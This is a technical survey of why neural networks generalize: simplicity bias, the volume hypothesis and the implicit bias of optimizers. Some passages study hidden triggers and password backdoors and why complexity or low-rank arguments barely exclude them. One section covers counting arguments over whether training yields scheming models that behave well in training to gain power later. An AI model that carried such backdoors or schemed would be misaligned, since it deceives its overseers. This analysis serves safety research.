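Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards simplicity, by making its output a sum of sine waves in which all frequencies contribute equally. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is of no practical use because nothing biases it towards the better functions among those that fit the data. The bias towards simplicity in other networks therefore comes from particular architectural choices, which developers have probably kept because they work well on real data.

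### Very wide networks

In the limit of infinite width, the random functions that networks compute before training are distributed exactly as a Gaussian process. A network with one hidden layer of n neurons outputs Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). If the output weights aⱼ have mean zero and variance 1/n, this is a sum of many small independent terms. By the central limit theorem, the outputs on any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as n grows, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process. The covariance between the outputs on x and x′ is the average of σ(w·x + b)σ(w·x′ + b) over the random incoming weights and bias. A similar argument works for deeper networks, one layer at a time.

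The covariance helps explain why simple functions are common. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs of equal length have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, so they have the same sign 60% of the time. A second hidden layer raises the correlation to 0.49 and the chance of matching signs to 66%. Functions that give most inputs the same label are therefore much more probable than they would be if each label were an independent coin flip.

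Valle Pérez and colleagues used this limit to estimate probabilities in networks too large to sample directly, and found that it agreed well with networks of finite width. But standard training barely moves the weights of very wide networks, so they learn essentially no new internal features from the data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues think feature learning is likely to be an important reason why finite networks outperform other methods on large datasets. The Gaussian process also describes a population of networks, so it doesn't explain how the weights of a particular network produce a behaviour.

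### Untrained language models have favourite words

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They alternate attention layers, which combine information from different positions, with small layered networks that process each position separately. Teney and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-2, an early transformer language model, tends to generate simple, repetitive sequences.

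In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that untrained transformers can also be strongly biased towards specific tokens. They fed random sequences to GPT-2-style networks and recorded which of about 50,000 tokens each network ranked as most likely to come next. In a network with 1.2 billion weights, a single token ranked first for up to 10.2% of the sequences, compared with 0.002% if all tokens were equally likely. Changing the seed changed which token most often ranked first, even when the networks had the same token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens).

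The effect varied greatly between architectures. In a small network in the style of LLaMA-2, a later language model, the token that came first most often did so for only 0.06% to 0.09% of the sequences. This is barely above the highest share that any token would be expected to reach by chance.

This happens partly because of the activation function. ReLU and GELU treat positive and negative numbers differently, so their outputs have a nonzero average. The next random weight matrix turns this average into a direction shared by every input. Attention strengthens the effect because, before training, it does little more than average the preceding positions, which preserves what they share and cancels much of what differs. In a simplified model, one random layer gave unrelated inputs a similarity of 0.31, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Adding a second such layer raised this to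 0.49, while adding attention raised it to 0.98. In 76 of the 100 networks tested, the token that best matched the shared direction was also the favourite.

Training does not completely erase these traces. Li and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models from four different seeds on about ten billion tokens, then tested whether each model's internal responses to random inputs correlated with those of its untrained version. The correlations were weak but statistically significant for all four seeds, with p-values of 0.003 or less. Comparisons between different seeds gave p-values of 0.035 or more, although all the models had seen the same data in the same order.

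The method also recognized five models fine-tuned from LLaMA-2-7B, one of them on 500 billion tokens. That test compared them with the trained base model, so it shows that the fingerprint survives fine-tuning, but not that a model of this size still carries traces of its initial weights. A detectable correlation also doesn't mean the seed has an important effect on behaviour.

A different property of untrained transformers does seem to affect trained ones. Averaging over i positions divides the variance by i, so the first position stands out even before training. Trained language models often attend strongly to the first token regardless of its meaning. When Li and colleagues rescaled the attention outputs to even out the variance, this pattern almost disappeared, and the model predicted text about as well as it did without rescaling. Because the rescaling was in place throughout training,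 the result is evidence about the architecture and not about the random weights alone.

### Simple is not the same as safe

Whether a function counts as simple depends on how its inputs are represented. If the single neuron receives −1 instead of 0 for FALSE and the distribution of its weights stays the same, the probability that it always outputs TRUE falls from 27.7% to 10.8%, while the probability that it computes AND rises from 1.5% to 4.4%.

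Any probability distribution over functions can be turned into a code that gives probable functions short descriptions, so every distribution favours functions that are "simple" in its own code. Kolmogorov complexity is a less arbitrary measure of simplicity, because switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes it by at most a constant. But for small functions, that constant can be larger than the complexity itself. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every method needs assumptions that help in some circumstances and cause failure in others.

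Teney and colleagues found one such failure in ReLU networks. They trained networks to add several whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by a fixed number was small. This rule takes one line of code, but its answer changes rapidly as the inputs change. On the harder versions, a ReLU network fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded once the researchers adjusted the scale of the values going into those functions.

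A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to learn the wrong feature. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each next to a coloured band whose intensity matched the digit. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity relied on the colour, and those with an intermediate preference were best at recognizing the digits. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems should arouse suspicion because they probably depend on superficial features that will not work on other data.

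The complexity bound also does little to rule out hidden triggers. Reversing the output of any function of seven TRUE-or-FALSE inputs on one of the 128 input combinations adds such a trigger. Describing the altered function takes at most 7 extra bits to specify the combination, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the change. If a is 1, those 7 bits lower the bound for each altered function by a factor of 128. But there are 128 such functions, so the bound on their total probability falls only by the factor from the fixed number of bits. The same is true of a password of any length, because each extra bit halves the bound for a particular password and doubles the number of possible passwords. Random networks may contain such triggers far less often than the bound allows, but the experiments on overall complexity did not measure how often they occur.

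## Whether training picks solutions in proportion to their volume

Random weights tend to compute simple functions, but developers deploy trained weights. According to the volume hypothesis, training is most likely to find the solutions with the most volume in weight space, where a region's volume is its probability under the initialization distribution. If so, a function that is common among random networks that fit the data would also be common among trained networks, and a defender could learn about trained networks by studying random ones.

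### What the hypothesis claims

The strong version of the claim is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The density of trained weights would then be proportional to ρ(θ)e^(−L(θ)), where ρ(θ) is the initialization density and L(θ) is the total training loss. Two networks with the same loss and the same initial density would be equally likely results, and the optimizer would add no bias of its own.

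In theory, SGD would pick solutions roughly in proportion to their volume under certain conditions. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant learning rate moves towards a minimum of the loss and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the weights it visits are approximately samples from the posterior near that minimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) adds that the match would be exact if the gradient noise were constant, equally strong in every direction, and at the right level.

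In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) consider the strong version likely false, partly because real gradient noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves steeply. Training can differ from the posterior even without noise, for example when the loss is ½(10a² + b²) and a and b start as independent standard Gaussians. Gradient descent run in tiny steps for one unit of time shrinks a by a factor of e¹⁰ and b by a factor of e. This leaves a with about 1/8,100 of the spread of b, compared with 43% in the posterior.

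This mismatch may be harmless if all the networks at the bottom of one valley, or basin, behave alike. Scherlis and Belrose therefore prefer a weaker version, in which the probability that training ends in a basin is proportional to the basin's volume, but the distribution inside the basin can differ from the posterior.

They also propose a version that allows the optimizer some preferences between basins. For two regions A and B with low training loss,

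log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [vol(A)/vol(B)] + log [f_A/f_B],

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, and f_A is the average density ratio between the trained-weight and initialization distributions over A. The hypothesis is then that the volume term is larger than the density term. Suppose A has a million times the volume of B, but training favours points in B by a factor of 100. Training still ends in A 10,000 times as often. If B contains the dangerous networks, though, a defender who relied on volume alone would underestimate the danger a hundredfold.

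Researchers mostly use the volume hypothesis to explain why networks generalize, that is, why they do well on new data. The explanation works only if most solutions, by volume, generalize well and training behaves like a random draw from the solutions. Either condition can be true without the other. A defender who wants to replace trained networks with random ones relies on the second condition.

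### Tests with small training sets

The most extensive evidence in favour comes from Mingard and colleagues, who estimated how often training finds each function and compared this with the function's posterior probability. They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on two-way classification tasks, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and film reviews. Among functions with no training errors, posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. SGD mostly found a tiny fraction of these functions, those with high posterior probability. Within that fraction, how often SGD found a function still correlated closely with its posterior probability. Adam and three other variants of SGD gave similar results. They concluded that the posterior determines which functions training finds to a first approximation, with smaller differences that depend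 on the optimizer and its settings.

A close correlation across hundreds of orders of magnitude still allows errors of a factor of 100, which in safety work could turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one. Mingard and colleagues also approximated the posterior with the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks, rather than sampling it directly.

Chiang and colleagues avoided that approximation in 2022 with Guess and Check, which samples the posterior exactly by drawing random weights until a network fits every training example. They compared the accepted networks with SGD-trained networks of similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights, and found that both were about equally accurate on new data. They concluded that the optimizer's bias is secondary.

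Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this agreement to an unusual initialization. They generated 2,000 small image classifiers with each method, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When every weight started uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish once the network classifies the training images correctly, and SGD nearly stops. With standard, smaller initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy stayed about the same, because rescaling the layers of these ReLU networks doesn't change which digit they predict.

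Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found with Guess and Check. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training improved nearly all of them on new images, and they ended up about as good as networks trained from ordinary initial weights. In this setting, SGD finds the solutions that generalize best even though they take up a small share of the volume.

Networks with more neurons per layer did better under SGD but not under Guess and Check, and the probability that random weights fit the data didn't change with width. SGD also found solutions that left more room between the training images and the boundary where the answer changes. Adding layers made Guess and Check worse and made SGD worse or no better, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

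Part of the disagreement with Mingard and colleagues may come from when training stopped. They ended most runs as soon as the training errors reached zero, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data, which gave SGD time to move away from the first solution it found.

Guess and Check can't be used to find out what happens with realistic amounts of data, because it would take too many tries. Random guessing gets all the labels right for 16 images once in 65,536 tries, and for 32 images once in about four billion. Peleg and Hein used no more than 32 training images.

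### Opposite results for width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves theorems about the simpler problem of recovering an unknown matrix from too few measurements to determine it. Each measurement is a known weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The unknown matrix has low rank, which means that all its rows are combinations of the same few rows. The model is a product of weight matrices, W = W_d⋯W₁, optionally with an activation function between them. Its error on "new data" is its error on the weighted sums that the measurements leave undetermined.

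By the theorem on width, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data as the layers grow wider at fixed depth. This happens because the entries of W approach independent Gaussians with equal variance, so the measured sums carry no information about the unmeasured ones. Similarly, in the model with two weights, fitting the one example left the perpendicular direction random. With Gaussian weights, the advantage over ignoring the data is at most a constant divided by the square root of the width.

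Gradient descent does much better on this problem. By an earlier theorem, it recovers the matrix approximately with high probability when the network has two layers and no activation function, the initial weights are very small, and the measurements are suitable. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proved case in which random solutions generalize worse than those from gradient descent.

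The theorem on depth gives the opposite result. With the width fixed and the product W rescaled to have norm one, the probability that Guess and Check generalizes badly falls in proportion to 1/d as the number of layers d grows. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others. Over many layers these differences multiply until one direction dominates and the product is close to rank one. The theorem assumes that the unknown matrix also has rank one, so random deep networks have the right structure before they see any data. This bias toward rank one would presumably hurt generalization if the unknown matrix had full rank.

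Experiments on five-by-five matrices with 15 measurements agreed with both theorems, including for one activation function that the proofs do not cover. But the theorems contain unknown constants, so they can't be used to calculate how wide or deep a network has to be. The width theorem also assumes that how closely a solution must fit the measurements is fixed in advance, so Guess and Check might still work at any given width if the required fit were much stricter. Random solutions got better with depth in this matrix problem but worse in the image experiments of Peleg and Hein, so neither result supports a general rule about deep networks.

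### Counting solutions with more data

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a way to study random solutions for up to 600 training images in ten classes. They restricted every weight to −1 or 1, so that volume becomes a count of networks. Their base model has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible networks. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of networks that label A training images and Q test images correctly.

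Nobody can check all those networks, and random sampling would almost never find one that fits the training set. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy. The algorithm walks through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time, and it keeps a running estimate of g for each pair (A, Q), starting at 1 for every pair. It accepts a move to a new pair with probability

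min(1, g(old pair)/g(new pair)),

using the current estimates. The walk is therefore drawn towards pairs that seem rare. After each step the algorithm multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, initially about 2.718, which makes a return less likely.

At first, the walk visits pairs with many networks more often, so their estimates grow until it visits all pairs about equally often. The algorithm then replaces f with its square root, which makes the corrections finer, and repeats the process. When f is almost exactly 1, the ratios between the estimates approximate the ratios between the true counts. If one pair has a thousand times as many networks as another, the walk then accepts only one in a thousand proposed moves from the rarer pair to the more common one, which cancels the difference in numbers. To save time, Pakman and colleagues tracked only networks with at most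 five training errors and ran several walks on overlapping ranges of test accuracy. The longest computation took 645 hours.

Among the networks with no training errors, they took the test accuracy with the highest count as the result of random sampling. The base model gave these results on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits:

| Training images | Random solutions | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
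|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Gradient descent here used all the training images at each step. It was less accurate with small batches, where the gaps were 27.4, 11.7 and 6.7 points. The gap was also smaller at 600 images than at 30 with a deeper model, a wider model and a second dataset, of clothing images, though in a few cases it grew slightly between 300 and 600.

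Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. The error rates are mixed evidence for this. With 30 MNIST training images, random solutions of the base model made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 images they made 2.2 times as many. Compared with small-batch training, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. The accuracy gap in percentage points should narrow somewhat whenever two methods both approach 100%, so a narrower gap is weak evidence that their distributions are converging.

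The counts also became more concentrated as the training set grew, meaning that random solutions differed less in test accuracy. This would help a defender if other properties also varied less, but the experiment measured only accuracy. Pakman and colleagues stress that binary weights and small models differ from standard practice.

Experiments with ordinary continuous weights have found random solutions that perform better on test data than trained ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, treated the weights like the particles of a physical system and estimated the volume at each combination of training loss and test performance. Entropy here is the logarithm of that volume. The journal version of April 2026 reports that, at low training loss, high-entropy networks generally outperformed networks trained with SGD and similar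 methods across four tasks. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and according to Pakman and colleagues it disappeared in one example once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues count this as support for the volume hypothesis, since most of the volume belongs to networks that generalize well. But it is also evidence that training is not a random draw from that volume, because a random draw would have done better than SGD did. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* offers an explanation based on grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. The optimizer may "cool" the network too fast and trap it in a solution that does not generalize, much as rapid cooling turns a liquid into glass instead of a crystal.

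Networks from the two methods can also differ when their accuracy is the same. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that all generalized on modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic with remainders. Some were sampled by volume, and others were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. After the networks memorized additional noisy data, the sampled ones still had about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW ones dropped to about 75%. Matching accuracy is therefore not enough to show that random solutions can stand in for trained ones in a safety analysis.

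### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the "local volume" of a single trained network, which is the volume of the surrounding region of weights that give similar predictions. They measure similarity with the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. A weight setting is in the region if the average divergence from the trained network's predictions never exceeds a threshold, usually 0.01 nats, along the straight line from the trained weights to that setting.

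Scherlis and Belrose measure the neighbourhood by picking a random direction and searching for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the threshold. If every point in weight space counted equally, the neighbourhood's volume would be proportional to the average of r^N over all directions, where N is the number of weights. They instead weight points by the Gaussian initialization density, because some weights don't affect the network's outputs on the test inputs, which can make the unweighted volume infinite.

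For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that a random draw from the initialization distribution has about a 1 in 10^(360,000,000) chance of landing in this neighbourhood. The negative logarithm of this probability can be read as the length of a description of the network, about 39 bits per weight. The estimate leaves out distant weight settings with the same behaviour. Counting the settings that only reorder neurons would change little, since even a million interchangeable neurons would lower the exponent by less than 6 million.

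The estimate is probably too low, because most of the volume lies in the few directions where the region extends unusually far, and random sampling tends to miss them. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% farther contributes about 10^134,000 times as much volume. For example, a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with half its semi-axes of length 1 and half of length 100 has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a random direction has about half its squared length along the short axes, so it reaches the surface at a distance of about 1.4. An estimate from typical directions is therefore too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

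Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimates average to the true volume over all possible samples, so the probability that an estimate is at least 10^m times too large is at most 10^(−m). Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat a higher estimate as a better one. They raised their estimates by sampling more often in directions where the network is less sensitive, using records that Adam keeps of past gradients. They say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

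They also tested whether networks that generalize badly have smaller volumes. They trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to generalize badly by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. It still fitted the ordinary training data, but its final local volume was smaller than that of a normally trained network. The difference appeared even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, the network that was rewarded for mistakes had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other's only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

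Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors and scheming. But spoiling changed the classifier's answers on many images, while a hidden trigger may affect almost none. If a trigger based on a 100-bit password reduced the volume only by the probability of guessing the password, the change would be about 30 orders of magnitude, whereas individual samples in these experiments vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude.

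Local volume is also only one of the two terms that determine how often training finds a region. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the whole probability by measuring the set of initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour.

A related quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how quickly the volume around a minimum shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss, c, shrinks. For small c, the volume is roughly proportional to c^λ. With N weights, λ is N/2 when the loss rises quadratically in every direction. Directions that leave the loss unchanged make λ smaller. For example, with two weights and loss w₁², λ is 1/2 rather than 1. A low λ indicates a broad basin and, in this sense, a simple solution.

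Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use λ to explain how a Bayesian learner could prefer a simple misaligned solution to a complex aligned one. With n training examples, the negative log of a region's posterior weight is approximately nℓ + λ log n, where ℓ is the lowest average loss in the region, so regions with a lower total are more probable. If the aligned solution has a loss lower by 0.001 but a λ higher by 50, this approximation makes the misaligned solution more probable until n reaches about 670,000. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the weights that the posterior favours.

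### Counting arguments for scheming

A dispute about scheming also depends on how to measure the space of solutions. A scheming AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) includes a "strict" counting argument with roughly these steps:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
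2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning high reward is a means to many different goals.
3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among models that earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, SGD will therefore probably select a schemer.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, because it isn't clear how the last step of the strict version follows. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

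Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions and mainly dispute the step from numbers to probabilities. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalize. In their example, a network was trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in adding two four-digit numbers. An astronomical number of functions fit those 992 problems, and practically all of them get most other sums wrong, yet the network learned to add. Networks can also represent bad solutions, since researchers can produce them by deliberately spoiling the training.

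Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to assume all possibilities are equally likely. They say the results depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and they see no reason to apply the assumption to an AI system's goals. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others replied that the overfitting example counts functions when it should count weight settings or programs. A simple function leaves more weights or bits free to vary, so more weight settings or programs compute it. Counted this way, solutions that generalize can outnumber those that don't, and the failure of the overfitting example does not refute a counting argument for scheming.

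Another reply was that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A program could contain the instruction to pursue whatever goal is stored in a certain place, and that place could hold almost any goal. Each particular goal is improbable, but there are many of them, and these two effects cancel out, as they do for password triggers.

In a toy calculation, the disagreement comes down to whether the machinery for scheming or the intended goal takes more bits to specify. The calculation assumes that every extra bit in a program's description halves its probability, that the machinery takes M extra bits, and that the intended goal takes G bits. Schemers can have any goal, so the bits needed to specify each one don't lower their combined probability, and schemers are 2^(G−M) times as probable as models with the intended goal. If M is 100 and G is 120, schemers are favoured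 by about a million to one, and if the numbers are swapped, models with the intended goal are favoured by the same factor.

Both sides have arguments about M. One commenter argued that a powerful system would already be able to plan and deceive, so using that ability for scheming would add little. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a separate place for goals, because a network trained as a whole for one task usually does better than one built from reusable modules. They also argue that scheming needs long chains of reasoning and abrupt changes in behaviour, both of which networks tend to avoid. Deception may also take more computation per answer than honesty, and description length doesn't count that computation.

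Some critics accepted these weightings but argued that, if simplicity sets the probabilities, the number of possible goals is not informative by itself. One of them cited a game-playing system that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games fixed the problem, although countless stranger strategies would also have fitted those games. A defender of counting replied that, under any reasonable weighting, most of the probable solutions would still not generalize the way people want.

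The post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle.

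One commenter on the post suggested a definite measure, all possible weight settings of an enormous transformer, and argued that only a vanishingly small fraction of the superintelligent ones would be friendly to humans. The post's author replied by analogy that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how training works.

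For a particular training recipe, the right measure is the distribution of weights it produces, and volume is useful only as an approximation to that distribution. Peleg and Hein found a large difference between the two on a task with 16 images, which happened to favour good solutions. Even if everyone agreed on the relative volumes of schemers and non-schemers, the optimizer could still change the odds of getting a schemer. Neither side has an estimate of the volumes or of the optimizer's effect.

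## How the optimizer chooses among solutions that fit the data

Training and random sampling find different solutions even on a task with 16 images, so the optimizer must favor some solutions that fit the data over others. This tendency is called an implicit bias when no term in the loss rewards it. For example, gradient descent on the two-weight model converges to the point on the line of perfect fits that is nearest its starting point. Classifiers have a different bias, which in the simplest case doesn't depend on the starting point.

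### The maximum-margin theorem

A linear classifier with weights w labels an input x by the sign of w·x. If we reverse the sign of every input whose label is −1, the classifier is right about an example exactly when w·x is positive. The data are linearly separable if some w makes w·x positive for every example. The standard loss for this problem is the logistic loss, which is the sum of log(1 + e^(−w·x)) over the examples. It never reaches zero on separable data, so gradient descent keeps making the weights larger, even though only their direction affects the labels the classifier assigns.

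Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, it is the direction of the shortest vector ŵ with ŵ·x ≥ 1 on every example. The theorem covers every separable dataset, every starting point and every step size below a limit that depends on the data. The loss must be smooth and decreasing, with a slope that shrinks exponentially. After t steps the weights are

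w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets.

The proof depends mainly on which examples still affect the weights late in training. For large w·x the logistic loss is close to e^(−w·x), so gradient descent moves the weights in the direction Σ e^(−w·x)x. If w·x is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first example's coefficient in this sum is about 22,000 times the second's. Late updates are therefore almost entirely positive combinations of the examples nearest the boundary. Because the weights grow without limit, these updates eventually outweigh the starting point. If a direction separates the data and is a positive combination of the examples nearest its boundary, it satisfies the conditions that define the maximum-margin separator. In a small dataset that Soudry and colleagues used as an illustration, the nearest examples are (0.5, 1.5)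 and (1.5, 0.5), along with their mirror images under the opposite label. The solution ŵ is (0.5, 0.5), a quarter of the sum of the first two.

The weights approach their limiting direction very slowly, with the distance shrinking only as 1/log t, where t is training time. A simple case has one example x = (1, 0), the loss e^(−w·x), and steps so small that training can be treated as continuous. Weights that start at (0, 1) are then (log(1 + t), 1) at time t, and the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). The angle between them is 8.2 degrees at t = 1,000 and 4.1 degrees at t = 1,000,000, when the loss has already fallen to one millionth. The angle doesn't fall to one degree until t is nearly 10²⁵.

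This slow drift can matter in practice. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% after 50 passes to 8.9% at the end, although the training error had reached zero by pass 2,000. Over the same period the held-out loss more than doubled, because larger weights make the classifier assign higher probability to its remaining wrong answers.

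The exponential tail of the loss is essential, because losses with heavier tails can lead to directions other than the maximum-margin one (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*). They also proved that for the exponential loss, step sizes that compensate for the vanishing gradient improve the convergence rate from 1/log t to log t/√t.

### Networks with more than one layer

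*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. A ReLU network without biases has this property, with L equal to its number of layers. Dividing the smallest margin on the training data by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of weights, gives a normalized margin that depends only on the direction of θ.

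The theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitesimally small training steps. For steps of ordinary size, it requires a smooth activation function. In experiments on handwritten digits, the margin also grew in networks with biases, which the theorem does not cover. It grew slowly at a constant learning rate and much faster when the learning rate rose as the loss fell. The rising rate drove the training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

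The conclusion for deep networks is weaker than for linear classifiers. Lyu and Li proved that any limiting direction is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the margin problem, meaning that it satisfies conditions every best solution must satisfy. These conditions guarantee the largest possible margin in a linear model, but in a deep network directions with smaller margins can also satisfy them, so training may end at one of those.

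Squared loss on a product of matrices leads to a different kind of bias. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied networks without activation functions, whose N layers multiply to a single matrix W. Any matrix stretches inputs by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions. These amounts are its singular values, and the rank is the number that are not zero. Arora and colleagues proved that under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, and with layers suitably balanced at the start, a singular value σ changes at the rate

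dσ/dt = −N σ^(2−2/N) g,

where g is the slope of the loss in the corresponding direction. For two or more layers, a small singular value therefore grows slowly until it reaches a certain size.

For example, suppose two singular values start at 0.001, their directions stay fixed, and the loss pushes the first twice as hard as the second. When the first reaches 1, the second is at about 0.5 with one layer, 0.03 with two layers, and 0.006 with three. If training stops there, the deeper networks are nearly rank one. This bias depends on starting with small values. If both started at 0.1 in the two-layer network, the second would reach 0.32.

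Arora and colleagues found evidence against an earlier conjecture that two-layer factorization always finds the solution with the smallest sum of singular values. They tested it on 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 with most entries missing. When few entries were available, gradient descent found matrices with a lower effective rank but a larger sum of singular values than that solution, and using three layers strengthened the effect. They suspect that no single norm describes the bias. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (Hou, Sra and Yurtsever, 2025) reports that the low-rank tendency persists in experiments where the weights grow without bound, a case that many theories exclude.

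Low rank does little to protect against a hidden trigger. Adding a rank-one matrix to a layer can change the layer's output for inputs with a component in one chosen direction, without changing it for any other input.

### Adam, Muon and the choice of norm

Among all steps of a given Euclidean length, gradient descent takes the one that lowers the loss fastest. Other ways of measuring length give other optimizers. If the length of a step is the largest change to any single weight, the best step changes every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. Adam behaves much like this, because it divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. Muon, a newer optimizer for the weight matrices of language models, measures a step by its largest singular value, called the spectral norm. Its ideal step keeps the gradient matrix's singular vectors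 and sets all the nonzero singular values to 1.

Each of these optimizers has its own margin theorem for linear classifiers, with the margin measured in the optimizer's own norm. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) covers Muon. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the Adam and Muon results to multilayer networks, assuming a smooth activation, a suitably decaying learning rate, and weights that converge in direction. As in Lyu and Li's result, the limit is only guaranteed to be a KKT point.

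The choice of norm can determine how a model labels unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the only training example is (5, 2, 2, 2), with a positive label, and the weights start at zero. Gradient descent gives weights proportional to (5, 2, 2, 2), while Adam gives weights proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1). Both fit the example. On the new input (−5, 2, 2, 2), up to positive factors, the first model's score is −25 + 12 = −13 and the second's is −5 + 6 = 1, so they give opposite labels.

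These theorems describe idealized optimizers, and practical details such as batch size can change the limit. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean solution, as gradient descent does. One dataset consists of (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). Within each example all four entries have the same absolute value, so Adam's running average of squared single-example gradients is the same for every weight, and Adam scales all the weights' updates equally. Full-batch Adam squares the combined gradient instead and keeps its usual bias.

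Momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps, limits the effect of small batches for some related optimizers. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, analysed a family that includes Muon and a sign-based method related to Adam. For training without momentum, they could guarantee convergence on every separable dataset only with full batches. When momentum is added, small-batch training reaches nearly the maximum margin, and the gap shrinks to zero as the batch grows or the gradients are averaged over more steps.

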